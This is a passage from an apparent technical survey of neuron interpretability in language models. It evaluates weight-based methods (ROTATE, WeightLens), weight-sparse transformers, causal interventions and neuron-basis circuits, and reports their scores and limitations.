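|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness, best SAE method | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness, random baseline | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness, best SAE method | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Completeness, random baseline | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

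ROTATE's channels clearly beat both baselines, which is decent evidence that many of them are real. A simpler method that splits the neuron's original list into groups of 50 tokens reached a faithfulness of only 0.10 in Gemma.

Avrahamy and colleagues say that the channels cover the majority of the neurons' top activations, but the completeness scores are only 0.49 to 0.60, and a judge who guesses is right a fifth of the time. If the judge recognised the right description for a share $k$ of the texts and guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be $k + (1-k)/5$, so these scores imply that $k$ is between 36% and 50%.

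The completeness score also covers only the top of the activation range, so the invented neuron's channels could miss concept B entirely without lowering the score.

A further experiment covered weaker activations. Avrahamy and colleagues merged ROTATE's channel descriptions into descriptions of whole neurons and compared these with descriptions from a pipeline that starts from top-activating examples. On texts ranked 100 to 500 by activation, a language model preferred the ROTATE descriptions 63% to 69% of the time. Against a baseline that combined top examples with token lists, ROTATE was nearly tied on the top 100 texts and did better on lower-ranked ones. This fits the idea that weights contain information about weaker activations. However, the judge saw only activating texts, so the test did not penalise descriptions for being too broad.

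The method doesn't determine whether a neuron is monosemantic. It always runs the same number of searches, so the number of channels doesn't show how many meanings the neuron has. Someone would still have to decide whether "ride", "platform" and "school" are related.

### Tokens that activate a feature without context

WeightLens, one of the two methods that Golimblevskaia and colleagues introduce in *Circuit Insights*, adds a direct check on the token list. It works on the features of a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to imitate a whole MLP layer with sparse features instead of rewriting one set of activations. The procedure has three steps:

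1. Multiply the feature's input weights by the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, and keep only the tokens whose scores are extreme outliers.
2. Find features in earlier layers whose output weights match this feature's input weights unusually well, and add their tokens to the list.
3. Run the tokens through the model and keep those that actually activate the feature.

The method needs neither a corpus nor a language model to write the description. But it produced a validated description for only 32.7% of features in Gemma 2 2B, 58.8% in GPT-2 Small and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. The rest mostly depend on context, so no single token reliably activates them. Descriptions based on activations were also poor for these features, which suggests that the features themselves are hard to describe.

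The descriptions WeightLens did produce matched or beat the activation-based ones on clarity and responsiveness, which test whether texts that fit the description activate the feature. They scored lower on purity, which tests whether other texts activate it too, because the third step removes tokens that don't activate the feature but doesn't check for activating inputs missing from the list. A feature can therefore pass with "apologise" on its list and still fire on something unrelated in context.

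### Where vocabulary readings work

The matrix $U$ fits the vector at the end of the network, and vectors in other layers may not encode information in the same way. Of the five Gemma layers that Avrahamy and colleagues tested, the two in the table had the highest completeness. The other three scored 0.41 (layer 2), 0.44 (layer 8) and 0.37 (layer 24). In Llama, completeness was 0.36 in layer 8. All of these scores are still better than guessing.

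Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that the share of features with validated tokens dropped in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, but not GPT-2. They suspect the cause is how the newer models encode a token's position. Some neurons may have no vocabulary reading in any layer. Avrahamy and colleagues mention neurons that regulate the model's confidence and neurons that track position, both of which work in directions that have little to do with particular words.

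### A speech-verb neuron, weight by weight

Individual weights are easier to interpret in a network where most weights are zero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied models trained so that about 98% or 99% of their weights are zero. They set one remaining weight to zero, recorded where in a corpus the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program to recognise those places. The weight counts as interpretable if restoring it only in the places the program identifies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%. On text that the language model hadn't seen, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models passed reliably, against 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones.

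Their clearest comparison of the two views concerns neuron 2461 in a small model trained on simple stories. Judged by activations, measured before the nonlinear function, it is a speech-verb detector. Its highest values are on words such as "announced", "whispered" and "said", and its lowest are mostly on "is" and "are". The neuron has 86 nonzero input weights, and the 20 with the largest effects fall into five groups:

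| Role | Weights |
|---|---|
| Raise the activation on speech verbs | 6 |
| Lower it on mental verbs, such as "thought" and "believed" | 3 |
| Lower it on "would" and "could" | 1 |
| Respond to commas and full stops | 7 |
| Respond to specific words or phrases, such as "as" or "called out" | 3 |

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that what looks like a single detector makes several parallel decisions. This is true, but it doesn't make the neuron polysemantic, because monosemanticity depends on which inputs produce the neuron's output, not on how the weights compute it. A detector for speech verbs has to distinguish "said" from "thought", and weights that lower the activation on mental verbs are a natural way to do it. The neuron's most negative values also hardly matter to later layers, because GELU turns them into almost zero.

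The weight view also depends on a corpus, since the team found each weight's role by running text through the model. Some of these roles are tentative. The weight for "would" and "could" recovered only 27% of its effect and failed the test by itself.

### Testing a description by intervention

Most neuron descriptions identify the inputs that activate a neuron, but a neuron could respond to a concept without the model using that response. In 2023, Huang, Geiger and colleagues found high error rates in GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. They also tested whether each neuron carried the described concept through the model's computation, in which case changing its activation should change how the model handles that concept. Even for the most confident descriptions, they found little or no causal effect.

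That counts strongly against the descriptions as explanations of the model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what the neurons respond to, because other neurons may carry the same information and compensate for the change. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that this kind of redundancy is the likely reason steering single transcoder features had little effect, and they propose intervening on groups of features. Requiring a causal effect also has an odd consequence under the definition in the survey by Barez and colleagues, where a neuron whose activations don't affect the model can't be polysemantic, however mixed the inputs that activate it.

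Avrahamy and colleagues reuse Huang and colleagues' general set-up for their faithfulness test, but they intervene on weights instead of activations. To remove a channel $v$, scaled to length one, they compute

$$w_{\text{ablated}} = w - (w \cdot v)\,v$$

They assigned each of a neuron's 1,000 top examples to the channel that matched it best. Removing a channel pushed the neuron's activation towards zero on that channel's examples and left it almost unchanged on the others. To test the output side, they inserted the neuron's weights into a prompt that makes the model describe a vector in words. Removing a channel made its tokens 87% to 90% rarer in the model's answers, while removing a different channel made them somewhat more common.

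These results show that the channels are separate, but they partly follow from the method. An example belongs to the channel that its vector matches best, so removing that channel takes away a large part of the sum that activates the neuron. Neither test measures how the model's predictions change on ordinary text.

### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. Researchers have mostly built circuits from SAE features, on the assumption that it would take far too many neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a paper from the research organisation Transluce, tested that assumption on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The parents", for instance, the model should prefer "are" to "is". If $m$ is the difference between the scores of the two verbs, the faithfulness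 of a circuit $C$ is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model, $m(C)$ is the result when every unit outside the circuit has its average activation, and $m(\varnothing)$ the result when all units do. This is a different quantity from ROTATE's faithfulness. A perfect circuit scores 1, and the units outside it score 0 by themselves.

A circuit of about 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000 in the model, came close to both targets. A neuron used at two positions in a sentence counts as two units, so the number of distinct neurons could be lower. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller. Earlier work had found a large gap between the two, which Arora and colleagues attribute to the method for estimating each unit's importance and to the use of entries of the MLP layer's *output* vector as "neurons". Circuits built from those entries had to be about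 100 times larger than circuits built from activations inside the layer. This fits Elhage and colleagues' definition of a neuron, which excludes such entries.

The paper makes a strong case for including real neurons in any comparison with SAEs, but it is much weaker evidence that the neurons are monosemantic. The benchmark consists of sentences built from four templates, so a neuron could be useful for choosing between "is" and "are" and still have other meanings that never come up in those sentences.

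In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a large influence on the answer and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the group's label. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. This supports the labels of the 23 neurons, but the other 234 may be harder to understand.

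Arora and colleagues also tested one neuron on 50 such questions. Its automatic description was "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", and changing its activation was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions. This description did much better than those of the GPT-2 XL neurons that Huang and colleagues tested in 2023, but Arora and colleagues chose their neuron for its large influence, while Huang and colleagues chose theirs for their explanations.

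### Strong interventions and weak activations

Like a list of top examples, an intervention can miss what happens at lower activations. Setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum showed how the model responds to a value that never occurs naturally. If someone did the same to the invented neuron, later neurons that fire only when its activation is above 5 would respond, and the model might well start writing about A. This would not show what the model does with an activation of 3 on a B token.

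Arora and colleagues tested the capital neuron more gently, varying its activation only between zero and twice its normal value. But every question was about state capitals, where the description was supposed to hold, so the test could not reveal a second meaning on other text. Patch interventions like those in the Polysemanticity Index don't fill this gap, because they change the input and start from the neuron's strongest examples.

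One could instead adapt Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's procedure to whole neurons by setting the neuron to zero on ordinary text, ranking the tokens by how much the model's predictions change, and reading down the list until the tokens cover 90% of the total change. This still needs a corpus, but it selects examples by their effect instead of their activation. The many weak B activations would make up much of the list if they matter to the model, and little of it if they are just noise.
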